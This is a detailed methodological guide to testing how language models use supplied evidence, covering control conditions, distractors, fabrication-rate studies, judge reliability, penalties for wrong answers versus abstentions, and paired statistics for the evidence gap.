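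In one control condition, the model receives an irrelevant passage of the same length as the gold passage. This rules out the possibility that extra text alone changed the answers. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 study which found that, in over 60% of cases, unrelated text led six models to disregard answers they had learned in training. The AliceAI report found that irrelevant documents reduced scores by 30–40% compared with no context, and by 10% after training on examples with irrelevant text.

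Let C, I and G be accuracy in the closed-book condition, with an irrelevant passage and with gold evidence. The evidence gap then splits into two parts:

G − C = (G − I) + (I − C)

Suppose a model's accuracy is 60% closed-book (C), 50% with an irrelevant passage (I) and 95% with the relevant passage (G). The 35-point gap between C and G is then a 45-point gain from the content of the relevant passage minus a 10-point loss from having any passage in the prompt. This split is meaningful only if the prompt allows the model to answer from memory. *In RAG We Trust?* tested a model that had to answer only from the context. The model abstained in all 147 runs with irrelevant passages, although it knew most of the answers.

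The irrelevant passage should be ordinary prose. An easy choice is a passage from another question in the test, cut to the right length and checked to make sure it doesn't contain the answer. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested a small model on general-knowledge questions with about 4,000 tokens of padding. It scored 59.1% without padding, 57.5% with neutral text and 36.0% with blank space. Hiding the padding from the model is also a poor solution. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) had found that accuracy fell by at least 7.9% with 30,000 hidden tokens, and attributed the loss to length. But when Liu asked a model to find a code in a long text, its score fell by 46 points with 32,000 tokens of hidden padding and did not fall when the same padding was visible. The hiding itself seems to disrupt models, at least the small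 ones Liu tested.

Another arm places the gold passage among distractors. If accuracy stays high, the tester can rule out the possibility that the model succeeded only because it had nothing else to read. The type of distractor matters more than the amount of text. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Natural Questions with different mixtures of easy and hard distractors:

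| Share of distractors that are hard | Accuracy at 4,000 tokens | Accuracy at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.0% | 87.0% |
| 10% | 89.5% | 72.5% |
| 80% | 84.0% | 62.5% |

In the long prompts, the first 10% of hard distractors caused more than half of the total loss. But some near-misses do little harm in short prompts. When Wang and colleagues put a fact about the wrong year, place or person next to the gold passage, models still chose correctly 98.8% of the time. The tester should therefore report both the number of distractors and how similar they were to the evidence.

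In the last of the three arms, the tester removes the answer from the gold passage and adds a neutral sentence to keep the length the same. This helps to rule out the possibility that the passage merely jogged the model's memory. If a model scores 60% closed-book, 75% with the answer removed and 95% with the full passage, about 15 of the 35 points may come from reminders in the surrounding text. The arm also shows whether the model invents an answer when the passage doesn't contain one. (Altered evidence, in which the tester changes the answer instead of removing it, is a stronger check on where answers come from.)

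### A study of 172 billion tokens

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) is the largest study of such inventions. It covers 35 open-weight models, with 1 billion to 480 billion parameters, in 4,264 runs that processed about 172 billion tokens. Roig used documents totalling about 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens, set the temperature to 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, and ran each setting eight times.

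The method comes from Roig (2025), *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*. A program fills a database with invented people, properties and companies, then uses templates to turn it into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. The answers are therefore known in advance, and no model can have memorised them. Some questions are traps about people who appear in none of the documents, or about terms missing from a particular lease. The only correct reply to these questions is "Unknown" or "N/A". The fabrication rate is the share of trap questions that a model gets wrong.

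The table gives the lowest fabrication rate that selected models achieved at any temperature.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 56.7% | Not tested |

At 32,000 tokens, the median model fabricated answers to about a quarter of the trap questions. Models that were similarly good at finding facts could have very different fabrication rates. GLM 4.5 Air answered 91.5% of single-document questions correctly and had a fabrication rate of 3.4%, while Llama 3.1 70B answered 90.2% correctly and had a fabrication rate of 49.5%. The two would have scored almost the same on a test that used only gold evidence, which is a good reason to include the arm with the answer removed.

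Seven of the 35 models had rates below 10% at 32,000 tokens, five of 26 did at 128,000, and none of 11 did at 200,000. Five of the seven best models at 32,000 tokens were not tested at 200,000, which makes the last result less worrying. Longer inputs contained more documents of the same kinds, so the study can't separate the effect of length from that of competing information. It also has no closed-book condition. It tested no proprietary models, and its models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to the best models available now.

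Temperature mattered less than the choice of model. Across 90 combinations of model, length and hardware, a temperature of 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of cases. Roig stresses that one of the three higher temperatures gave the lowest fabrication rate in 53% of cases. This is poor evidence against using 0, because one of the three would do so about 75% of the time if temperature made no difference.

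A better reason to avoid a temperature of 0 with long inputs is that models are more likely to get stuck repeating themselves. With 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B ran on until it hit the output limit in 14.1% of replies at a temperature of 0, and in 2.1% at a temperature of 1. At 32,000 tokens, the problem was negligible for most models.

### Choosing passage length and number of repeats

Most of these problems with length should not arise in the main comparison, because a snippet or abstract is far shorter than even Roig's shortest input. If people will use the model with long documents, the tester should add a condition at that length, since GLM 4.6's results at 32,000 tokens did not indicate how badly it would do at 200,000.

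Repeated runs show how much a score varies by chance. For one model at a temperature of 0, two servers with the same type of chip gave fabrication rates of 24.0% and 21.6%. A difference of that size hardly affects an evidence gap of 35 points, so three runs of each condition should be enough to confirm a large gap. Eight runs are more reasonable for distinguishing two models that differ by only a few points. But repeated runs don't make up for a small set of questions, and adding questions is often a better use of the same budget.

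Running a model at a temperature of 0 is not a substitute for repeated runs. *GYROval* (2026) cites the researcher Evan Miller's warning that it can bias the score. A model with a 60% chance of giving the right answer will give it every time at 0, so the score no longer reflects the model's uncertainty. In Miller's example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raises the expected score from two-thirds to three-quarters. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that users can't set GPT-5's temperature, and describes running the model three times instead.

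### Problems that show up in the logs

The tester should save every raw reply, the reason it ended, the number of tokens used and any tool calls. Empty replies often mean that the token limit was too low. In Canedo's study, 971 replies from two OpenAI models were empty because the models had used all 2,048 allowed tokens on reasoning. Canedo reran those prompts with a limit of 16,384. Empty replies were more common on difficult questions, so dropping them would have made the test easier. Marking them wrong would have treated the low token limit as a lack of knowledge.

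The tester should label refusals separately from wrong answers and "I don't know" answers, because a model may decline a medical question on safety grounds even when it could answer correctly. A passage about poisons might trigger refusals only in the grounded condition, so the tester should compare refusal rates before comparing accuracy.

Identical prompts often produce different replies. *In RAG We Trust?* reports that two runs at a temperature of 0.1 gave identical text only 88.4% of the time, though accuracy hardly changed. *GYROval* cites an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests at a temperature of 0 produced 80 different replies. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server usually processes several users' requests together, and that the size of the group can slightly alter the calculations. That can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

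Larger differences may mean that the software or the model has changed. DeepSeek V3.1's fabrication rate was 14.4% on one type of chip and 6.4% on another at the same settings. Roig suspects that different versions of the serving software caused the gap. Three of the six model names that Canedo used could point to a new version without notice. The tester should record exact versions where possible and alternate between the two conditions, so that any change affects both equally.

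A search tool left on can ruin the closed-book condition without causing a visible error. Signs that the model searched include recorded tool calls, web links in the replies and correct answers about events after its training data ends. The tester should discard the affected run and repeat it with search disabled, rather than remove only the replies that show these signs, because other replies may have used search without showing them.

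## Marking the answers

Each saved reply needs two verdicts: correct, wrong or abstained against the reference answer, and supported or unsupported against the passage.

For example, the reference answer to the footbridge question is 1921. The passage is the version with full evidence, which states that Ines Calder designed the bridge and was born in Leeds in 1921.

| Condition | Reply | Against the reference answer | Against the passage |
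|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 1921 | Correct | Agrees (checked afterwards) |
| Closed-book | 1931 | Wrong | Does not agree (checked afterwards) |
| Closed-book | I don't know | Abstained | Nothing to check |
| Grounded | 1921 | Correct | Supported |
| Grounded | 1921, in Bradford | Correct | Unsupported |
| Grounded | The passage does not say | Abstained | False, because the passage does say |

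The last reply counts as an abstention because it doesn't give a wrong year. The tester should still count such replies separately from a plain "I don't know", since they show that the model overlooked the evidence.

Some replies don't fit any label. If the right answer is 1921, "probably 1921" commits to an answer and can count as correct, but "1921 or 1931" doesn't commit to either year, and "the early 1920s" is true but imprecise. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues concede in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that correct, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete categories. The tester should write rules for these cases before reading any replies. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues add a fourth label, "unknown", for cases where the judge is unsure whether the reply matches the reference. A person can then read those replies.

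### Checking closed-book answers against the passage

A closed-book answer can't be faithful to a passage the model never saw. The tester can still check the answer against that passage, but should call the result something like "agreement with the evidence".

Checking the closed-book answers against the passages used for the grounded answers provides a baseline. Suppose the passages support 95% of a model's grounded answers and agree with 60% of its closed-book answers. Many of the grounded answers might then have matched the passages even if the model had ignored them.

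The check can also expose faulty questions. If a closed-book answer agrees with the passage but not with the reference answer, the passage and the reference answer probably conflict, or one of the verdicts is wrong.

### Matching the text

Exact match is the easiest way to mark correctness. A program compares the reply with the reference answer, usually ignoring capitalization, punctuation and words like "the". If the reference is "warmth", the program rejects "The ghost sprinkles warmth from his torch", which is correct but wordy. The required "Answer:" line reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a short answer can also take several forms. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a valid answer may fail exact match because it isn't on the list of accepted answers, so a failure doesn't by itself establish a hallucination.

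Numerical answers need a tolerance. One question in the closed-book part of the FACTS suite is about the boiling point of triphosgene, and any answer from 203 to 206 °C counts as correct, so 204 is right even though it would fail an exact match with "206".

A looser program could accept any reply that contains the reference answer. It would then accept "She was born in 1931, not 1921".

Exact match can also distort the evidence gap. The reference answer often comes from the passage, so a model that has the passage can copy its wording, while a closed-book model has to choose its own. If exact match rejects ten valid answers out of 100 in the closed-book condition but only two out of 100 in the grounded condition, it adds eight percentage points to the gap. Exact match is still useful as a first pass, as long as a more accurate method is used to mark the replies that fail it.

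### Entailment checkers and judges

An entailment checker is a model, usually a small one, trained to decide whether one text follows from another. The tester turns the question and reply into a statement, such as "The designer of the Marlow Street footbridge was born in 1921", and the checker decides whether it follows from the passage. These checkers take little compute to run and give repeatable results. However, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* that specialised classifiers tend to be limited to short texts or unable to do the reasoning that some claims require.

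A judge, meaning a general language model that follows marking instructions, handles varied wording better. For short answers with a reference, one good judge may be enough. Cheng and colleagues graded each closed-book reply three times with Gemini 2.5 Pro and averaged the grades. A panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 ranked the tested models in the same order. Averaging three grades from one model reduces random variation but doesn't remove any consistent bias.

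Judges may favour their own output. Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own responses 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. However, *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that a judge agreed with people about equally well on outputs from its own model family and from another. Using a judge from outside the families under test avoids this possible bias, and a panel is the next best option when that isn't possible.

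Agreement within a panel is only weak evidence that its verdicts are right, because judges trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. Three judges in *RECOM* (2026) agreed closely on faithfulness, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.853 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but that figure does not rule out shared mistakes.

A judge's own knowledge can also interfere with its verdicts. In *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) took correct news summaries and added details that the articles didn't contain. One version of a summary described Belfast as "a city of the United Kingdom", which is true but unsupported, and another described it as a city in America. Judges then sorted 1,336 summaries into three groups: no hallucination, true but unsupported, and false. GPT-4o's F1 score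 was 0.46, while random answers would get 0.32. F1 combines the share of cases a method finds with the share of its finds that are right. The true additions were the main difficulty, because the judges tended to accept details that matched their own knowledge.

The two verdicts should therefore come from separate requests to the judge. The correctness request should contain the question, the reference answer and the reply, without indicating which condition the reply came from. The support request should contain the question, the passage and the reply. It should leave out the reference answer, which might lead the judge to treat a correct reply as a supported one.

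### How FACTS Grounding marks a response

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, has the best-documented method for marking support in long answers. Each task consists of a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, and an instruction to use only the document. Judges then make two checks:

1. Does the response adequately address the request?
2. Does the document or the request support every claim that needs support?

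A response must pass both checks to count as accurate. The first check is meant to stop a model from scoring well with responses that contain almost no information. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a request for the main reasons a company's revenue fell. The response "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is supported by the financial report but gives no reasons.

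In version 1, the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A response failed the first check only if all three rejected it. This rule removed only the worst responses and lowered the final scores by 1–5%. For the second check, each judge marked every response separately, and the score was the average of the three pass rates.

Jacovi and colleagues chose the instructions for the second check by testing seven versions against human labels on about 400 responses. The results show why accuracy is a poor way to choose a judge. When prompted to give one verdict on the whole response, GPT-4o matched the human label 84.7% of the time, but it accepted 93.5% of the responses that people had labelled ungrounded. Its accuracy was high because well over 80% of the responses were grounded. When prompted to label each sentence, it matched the human label 80.5% of the time but accepted only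 32.3% of the ungrounded responses.

The judge models were scored by macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for grounded and ungrounded responses. Instructions to mark each response sentence by sentence raised GPT-4o's macro-F1 from 51.5 to 69.7 but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 61.9 to 56.0. A tester therefore needs to try the instructions on the judge that will use them.

Version 2 kept the same tasks but revised the judges' instructions and replaced the three judges with two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Cheng and colleagues compared the old judges, using the version 1 instructions, with the new judges, using the version 2 instructions, on a different set of 320 labelled responses. The table gives macro-F1 out of 100.

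| Judge | Used in | Test set for version 1 | Test set for version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Version 1 | 71.5 | 56.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Version 1 | 70.2 | 53.2 |
| GPT-4o | Version 1 | 69.7 | 59.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Version 2 | Not tested | 65.3 |
| GPT-5 | Version 2 | Not tested | 65.2 |

The new judges did better than the old ones on the same responses. The new judges' scores look lower than those reported for version 1, but the second test set seems to be harder, since all three old judges did much worse on it.

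The judges still made many mistakes. The published rates imply that people labelled 252 of the 320 responses grounded and 68 ungrounded. GPT-5 rejected 46 of the ungrounded responses and 69 of the grounded ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 33 ungrounded responses and 42 grounded ones. More than half of each judge's rejections were therefore wrong by the human labels.

Gemini's overall pass rate was nevertheless close to the human one (77% against 79%), because its two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled out, while GPT-5's was 64%. A judge can therefore estimate reasonably well how often a model is faithful and still be unreliable about any particular answer. Short answers checked against a few sentences should be easier to mark than these long responses, but a tester who wants to study individual errors should read the answers.

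### Marking a long answer claim by claim

A long answer may contain both supported and unsupported statements, so the marker first splits it into claims. Each claim should state one fact and make sense alone, which means replacing words like "she" with a name.

Suppose the footbridge passage now reads, "Ines Calder designed the Marlow Street footbridge, which opened in 1962. Calder was born in Leeds in 1921." A model asked about the designer replies:

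"Ines Calder designed the Marlow Street footbridge. She was born in 1921 in Leeds, a city in England. The bridge opened in 1964 and won a design award. I hope this helps!"

The marker can use the four labels from the FACTS instructions: supported, unsupported, contradictory, and no support needed.

| Claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ines Calder designed the Marlow Street footbridge | Supported | The first sentence of the passage states it |
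| Ines Calder was born in 1921 | Supported | The second sentence states it |
| Ines Calder was born in Leeds | Supported | The second sentence states it |
| Leeds is a city in England | Unsupported | True, but not in the passage |
| The footbridge opened in 1964 | Contradictory | The passage gives 1962 |
| The footbridge won a design award | Unsupported | The passage doesn't mention an award |
| I hope this helps! | No support needed | It isn't a factual claim |

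The passage supports three of the six factual claims, or 50%. Under the FACTS rule, the whole response fails, although it gives the right year of birth. The FACTS instructions let the judge use world knowledge that is "truly trivial", which might excuse the claim about Leeds. A tester should decide in advance how to treat such cases.

The all-or-nothing rule is harder on longer answers. If each claim has a 98% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with 20 claims passes about 67% of the time (0.98<sup>20</sup>). The share of supported claims doesn't have this problem, but a model can raise it by adding easy, irrelevant claims. The best approach is to report both measures, along with the average number of claims per answer.

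### How well automatic marks agree with people

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics: The Mirage of Hallucination Detection* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares six automatic methods with existing labels on five sets of responses. Four sets came from conversations based on a source text, and one came from question answering. The table gives weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for hallucinated and sound responses in proportion to how common each type is.

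| Method | Average of five sets | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Judge (GPT-4o mini) | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Combination of the other five methods | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Critic, an entailment checker | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Similarity in meaning to the source (K-BertScore) | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Questions generated from the response and answered from the source (Q²) | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Consistency scorer from the UniEval suite | 0.54 | 0.36 |

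Random marking would score 0.50–0.56. The judge had the best average and was the only method that agreed with the labels fairly consistently, but three others scored higher on question answering, the set closest to a grounded test. Critic, which had been trained on conversations, scored 0.74–0.83 on three of the four conversation sets but 0.49 on the other and 0.53 on question answering. The methods correlated weakly with one another, so two studies could reach different conclusions about the same model because they used different methods.

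The "mirage" comes from methods that label almost everything a hallucination. On one set of responses, the UniEval scorer labelled 2,949 of 2,950 as hallucinated. It still scored 0.75, against the judge's 0.84, because most of the responses were hallucinated.

Google's Gemma models often declined to answer, which gave them low similarity scores but good scores from Critic and the judge. The tester should therefore label abstentions first and exclude them from any similarity measure.

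The study's responses came from older models, and its judge was the small GPT-4o mini, though the main text calls it "GPT-4". More recent studies often report much better agreement, mostly measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations*, a judge's agreement with two annotators on 150 examples was 0.80 and 0.86, about as good as the annotators' agreement with each other (0.79). In *TimeSage-EV* (2026), a judge that marked faithfulness claim by claim agreed with a human annotator 98.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.92. In *MonperrusBench* (2026), leading models reached an F1 of 0.93 at spotting known errors in answers about the biography of its author, Monperrus.

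On other material, even recent judges do much worse. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, tested a faithfulness judge on FaithBench, a collection of summaries by modern models with human labels. Its AUROC was 0.71, meaning it rated a faithful summary above an unfaithful one 71% of the time, where chance is 50%. Together with the FACTS results, this suggests that judges have improved but their reliability still depends heavily on the material, so high agreement in another study does not guarantee high agreement on a new test.

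Two people should label a sample of the test's own replies, perhaps 150, drawn equally from both conditions. A judge that is stricter in one condition will distort the comparison, even if its overall agreement with the human labels is high.

Ludwick and Hsiao also argue that agreement with people doesn't by itself show that a judge is consistent. They changed texts in ways that should have a known effect on the score. Of 77 groups of such tests across five kinds of judge, 31 exposed at least one fault. A tester can run similar checks. Adding an invented sentence to a supported answer should change the verdict, but rewording an answer without changing its meaning should not.

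### Why wrong answers should cost more than abstentions

Once every reply has a label, the tester has to decide how to score abstentions. Suppose two models answer the same 200 closed-book questions:

| | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong | 10 | 160 |
| Abstained | 150 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 20% | 20% |
| Accuracy on questions attempted | 80% | 20% |
| Score with one point off per error | 30 | −120 |

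Two models that each answer 40 questions correctly on the same test have the same accuracy, even if a cautious one gives 10 false answers and one that guesses gives 160. If each correct answer earns one point and each error loses one, the cautious model scores 40 − 10 = 30 and the guessing model scores 40 − 160 = −120.

Scoring by accuracy also rewards the cautious model for guessing. If it guessed on the 150 questions it had skipped and got 10% right, it would add 15 correct answers and 135 errors. Its accuracy would rise from 20% to 27.5%, while its score with the penalty would fall from 30 to −90.

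Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists partly because developers select and train models to do well on tests that reward guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave some.

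OpenAI's post on the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. o4-mini was slightly more accurate, but with one point for each correct answer and one point off for each error, it would score −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

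The size of the penalty determines how sure a model should be before it answers. If the model has a probability p of being right and an error costs L points, its expected score from answering is:

p − L(1 − p)

An abstention scores 0, so answering raises the expected score only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). If that threshold is t, then L = t/(1 − t). A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. With a penalty of 9, even the cautious model would score 40 − 90 = −50, less than a model that always abstained. The penalty should therefore reflect how much harm an error would do, and results should include the score after penalties alongside the number of correct answers.

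Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, also argue that the question should state the penalty for a wrong answer. They call a question that states its scoring rule an "open rubric". Without one, a model may guess because the question doesn't indicate that guessing is discouraged.

Judging models only by accuracy can discourage a method of reducing hallucination. In one test, four leading models each answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and abstained if their two answers were inconsistent. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. The test doesn't show how much this incentive has shaped real models. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on more than half of its questions, so at least one developer has been willing to give up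 a little accuracy.

The main report of a two-condition test should give the number of correct, wrong and abstained replies in each condition, so that readers can calculate a score with any penalty for wrong replies. If the tester wants to rank models by a penalty score, the prompts in both conditions should state the same penalty.

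## Calculating the gap

The two accuracy scores give the evidence gap, but they don't show how many answers changed. A gap of 33 points on 200 questions could mean 66 answers improved and none got worse, or 96 improved and 30 got worse. To tell these cases apart, the tester sorts the questions into a four-cell paired table. The counts below are for two invented models that answered the same 200 questions. For now, "wrong" includes abstentions.

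| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both conditions | 110 | 30 |
| Right only with the evidence | 70 | 102 |
| Right only from memory | 4 | 10 |
| Wrong in both conditions | 16 | 58 |

### What each cell can mean

Questions that the model gets right in both conditions provide little information about how it uses evidence. Model A has 110 of these, and the count would be the same if it had ignored the passage every time.

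An answer that is right only with the passage is the best sign in the table that the passage helped. But the passage may have only prompted the model to recall something it had already learned, or the model may have guessed wrong without the passage and right with it.

A correct answer from memory and a wrong one with the passage suggest that the passage did harm, perhaps because the model took the wrong name or date from it. But the correct answer may have been lucky, or the model may have properly read a passage that contradicts the answer key. Extra text can also change a model's answers without misleading it. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions and sampled 20 answers to each question with the text and 20 without. On SimpleQA, the accuracy of Mistral-Large-3 fell by only 1.8 points, because gains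 on some questions offset much of the loss on others. Its success rate on individual questions moved by 9.6 points on average, even after a correction for chance, and fell by 51.6 points on the worst-affected tenth.

The "wrong in both" cell is the hardest to interpret. The passage may lack the answer, the reference answer may be wrong, the model may have misread a good passage, or the marker may have rejected a valid reply. The tester has to read the replies to find out which. If the grounded reply agrees with the passage, the problem is probably in the passage, the reference answer or the marking. A wrong reply is a reading failure only if the question and the passage are both sound.

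Such faults are common enough to check for. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a hand inspection of suspicious test items. The most common fault was that the test's construction or marking rules favoured the worse reply. Other items had inherited mistakes from older datasets or had no single best answer. Many of the items were comparisons between two replies, so short factual questions may have a different mix of faults.

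Wrong reference answers should usually count against every model, so they can explain at most about 16 of model B's 58 double failures. Bad passages could explain more, because model A may have already known those answers.

### From the cells to the gap

Let c be closed-book accuracy. The gain rate, g, is the share of closed-book misses that the model gets right with the evidence. The loss rate, l, is the share of closed-book successes that it gets wrong with the evidence. In the grounded condition, the model keeps a share 1 − l of its successes and adds a share g of its misses:

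grounded accuracy = c(1 − l) + (1 − c)g

Subtracting c gives the evidence gap:

gap = (1 − c)g − cl

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book accuracy (c) | 114/200 = 57% | 40/200 = 20% |
| Grounded accuracy | 180/200 = 90% | 132/200 = 66% |
| Evidence gap | 33 points | 46 points |
| Gain rate (g) | 70/86 = 81% | 102/160 = 64% |
| Loss rate (l) | 4/114 = 3.5% | 10/40 = 25% |

For model A, the formula gives 0.35 − 0.02 = 0.33, and for model B it gives 0.51 − 0.05 = 0.46.

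Model B has the larger gap even though it uses evidence worse. With evidence, it corrects a smaller share of its closed-book errors and gets a much larger share of its correct closed-book answers wrong. Its gap is larger only because its closed-book accuracy is so low. If the two models swapped closed-book accuracies but kept their own gain and loss rates, model A's gap would be 64 points and model B's would be 13. The gap therefore can't rank models on faithfulness.

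The gain rates are a fairer comparison, but they come from different sets of questions: the 86 that model A missed and the 160 that model B missed. Even models of similar size differ in which questions they can answer from memory. *HACK* tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For any two of them, both could answer about 82% of the TriviaQA questions that at least one could answer, and about 64% on Natural Questions. It is safer to compare gain rates on the questions that both models missed, and loss rates on those that both got right.

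### Ceiling effects

The gap can't exceed 1 − c, which is 43 points for model A and 80 for model B. One possible correction is to divide the gap by this maximum. Model A then scores 77% and model B 58%, which is at least the right order. However, the corrected score equals g − l × c/(1 − c), so the loss rate counts for more as closed-book accuracy rises. Its weight is 0.25 at model B's accuracy, 1.3 at model A's and 9 for a model that is right 90% of the time. Two models with the same gain and loss rates can therefore get different scores if their closed-book accuracy differs.

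Another option is to compare odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The evidence multiplies model A's odds by 6.8 and model B's by 7.8, so model B's increase is still slightly larger. Neither correction is as informative as reporting g and l.

Ceilings also complicate results on individual questions. Zhang and Long (2026) found this with a similar paired design in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, which reanalysed SkillsBench, a test of coding agents with and without "skills" (folders of written guidance). The data covered 1,421 agent-task pairs, with up to three runs of each pair per condition. Without the skill, the agent failed every run in 58% of pairs, so it couldn't get worse, and passed every run in another 18%, so it couldn't improve. The batch of results with stronger models showed a smaller average benefit (17.0 points against 22.0) and more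 frequent losses (12.8% against 10.0%). At least part of that difference arose because the stronger models had less room to improve and more room to get worse.

### Could the difference be chance?

The exact McNemar test measures how easily chance could produce a paired table. It uses only the questions whose result changed between conditions, because the others favour neither condition. If the passages made no difference, each of these questions would be equally likely to have changed in either direction.

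*RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) contains a real example that compares two models instead of two conditions. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 28 English questions without any context. GPT-4o-mini was right on nine that Gemini missed, and the reverse never happened. If the two models were equally accurate, the chance that all nine differences would favor the same model is 2 × (1/2)<sup>9</sup>, or 0.0039, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

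For model A, the p-value is the probability that 74 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 70 to 4, which is about 10<sup>−16</sup>. For model B's split of 102 to 10, it is about 2 × 10<sup>−20</sup>. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a report on a Yiddish language model, gives the calculation as one line of Python, `scipy.stats.binomtest(b, b+c, 0.5)`, where b and c are the two counts of changed results.

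These p-values aren't very useful, because a passage that contains the answer will almost certainly help. Model B's smaller p-value doesn't mean that it reads the passage better. The test is more useful for small effects, such as the difference between no passage and an irrelevant one.

The exact test can be too cautious for small effects. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives the example of 21 children tested for an airway problem before and after a transplant. Seven developed the problem and one lost it. The exact test gives p = 0.070. A variant called the mid-p test subtracts the probability of getting exactly the observed split from that value, which gives 0.039, below the usual threshold of 0.05. Across 9,595 scenarios with no real difference, the exact test's false alarm rate at that threshold never exceeded 3.7%. The mid-p test's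 rate stayed below 5%, and it was better at detecting real differences. A tester can reasonably use either test, but should choose before seeing the results.

### How precise is the gap?

A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value here, because it gives a plausible range for the gap. Let u be the number of questions that went from wrong to right, d the number that went from right to wrong, and n the total. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the gap, is:

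SE = √(u + d − (u − d)²/n) / n

The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For model A, this is 33 ± 7.1 points, or about 26 to 40. For model B, it is 46 ± 8.2, or about 38 to 54. Ignoring that both conditions used the same questions would widen model A's margin from 7.1 to 8.0. The benefit of pairing varies a lot. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) applied the same formula to models before and after extra training, and the paired standard errors were 18–91% of the unpaired ones.

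*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that simple intervals like this one are usually far too narrow on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The interval for model A's gap is fairly reliable, since Newcombe's interval, which works better with small samples, also runs from about 26 to 40. The loss rates are less certain, because model B's is based on only 40 questions. Its Wilson interval, a standard choice for a single percentage, runs from 14% to 40%. Model A's runs from 1% to 9%, so the two models' rates do seem to differ.

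Several questions about one passage provide less information than the same number about separate passages, because one confusing passage can cause a model to answer them all wrongly. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading comprehension test with many questions per passage.

Similarly, three runs of 200 questions don't amount to 600 questions. The tester should average the runs for each question, subtract the closed-book average from the grounded one, and calculate the standard error from the 200 differences. In an example of Miller's, where question difficulty is spread evenly, asking each question four times instead of once halves the variance (the square of the standard error). Doubling the number of questions does the same with half as many answers. But repeated runs are well worth doing when good questions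 are scarce, as they often are, and when randomness in the answers adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does, which Wang (2025) found is usually the case in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*.

### Comparing several models

Model B's gap exceeds model A's by 13 points. If the two gaps were independent, the 95% interval for that difference would be about 2 to 24 points. Because both models answered the same questions, the tester can improve on this estimate by comparing them question by question. For each model, a question scores +1 if the evidence improved the answer, 0 if it made no difference and −1 if it made the answer worse. The tester subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question and calculates the standard error from the 200 differences. This usually narrows the interval, because the two models tend to need the passage for the same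 questions. Halving the interval by adding questions would take about 800 questions in total.

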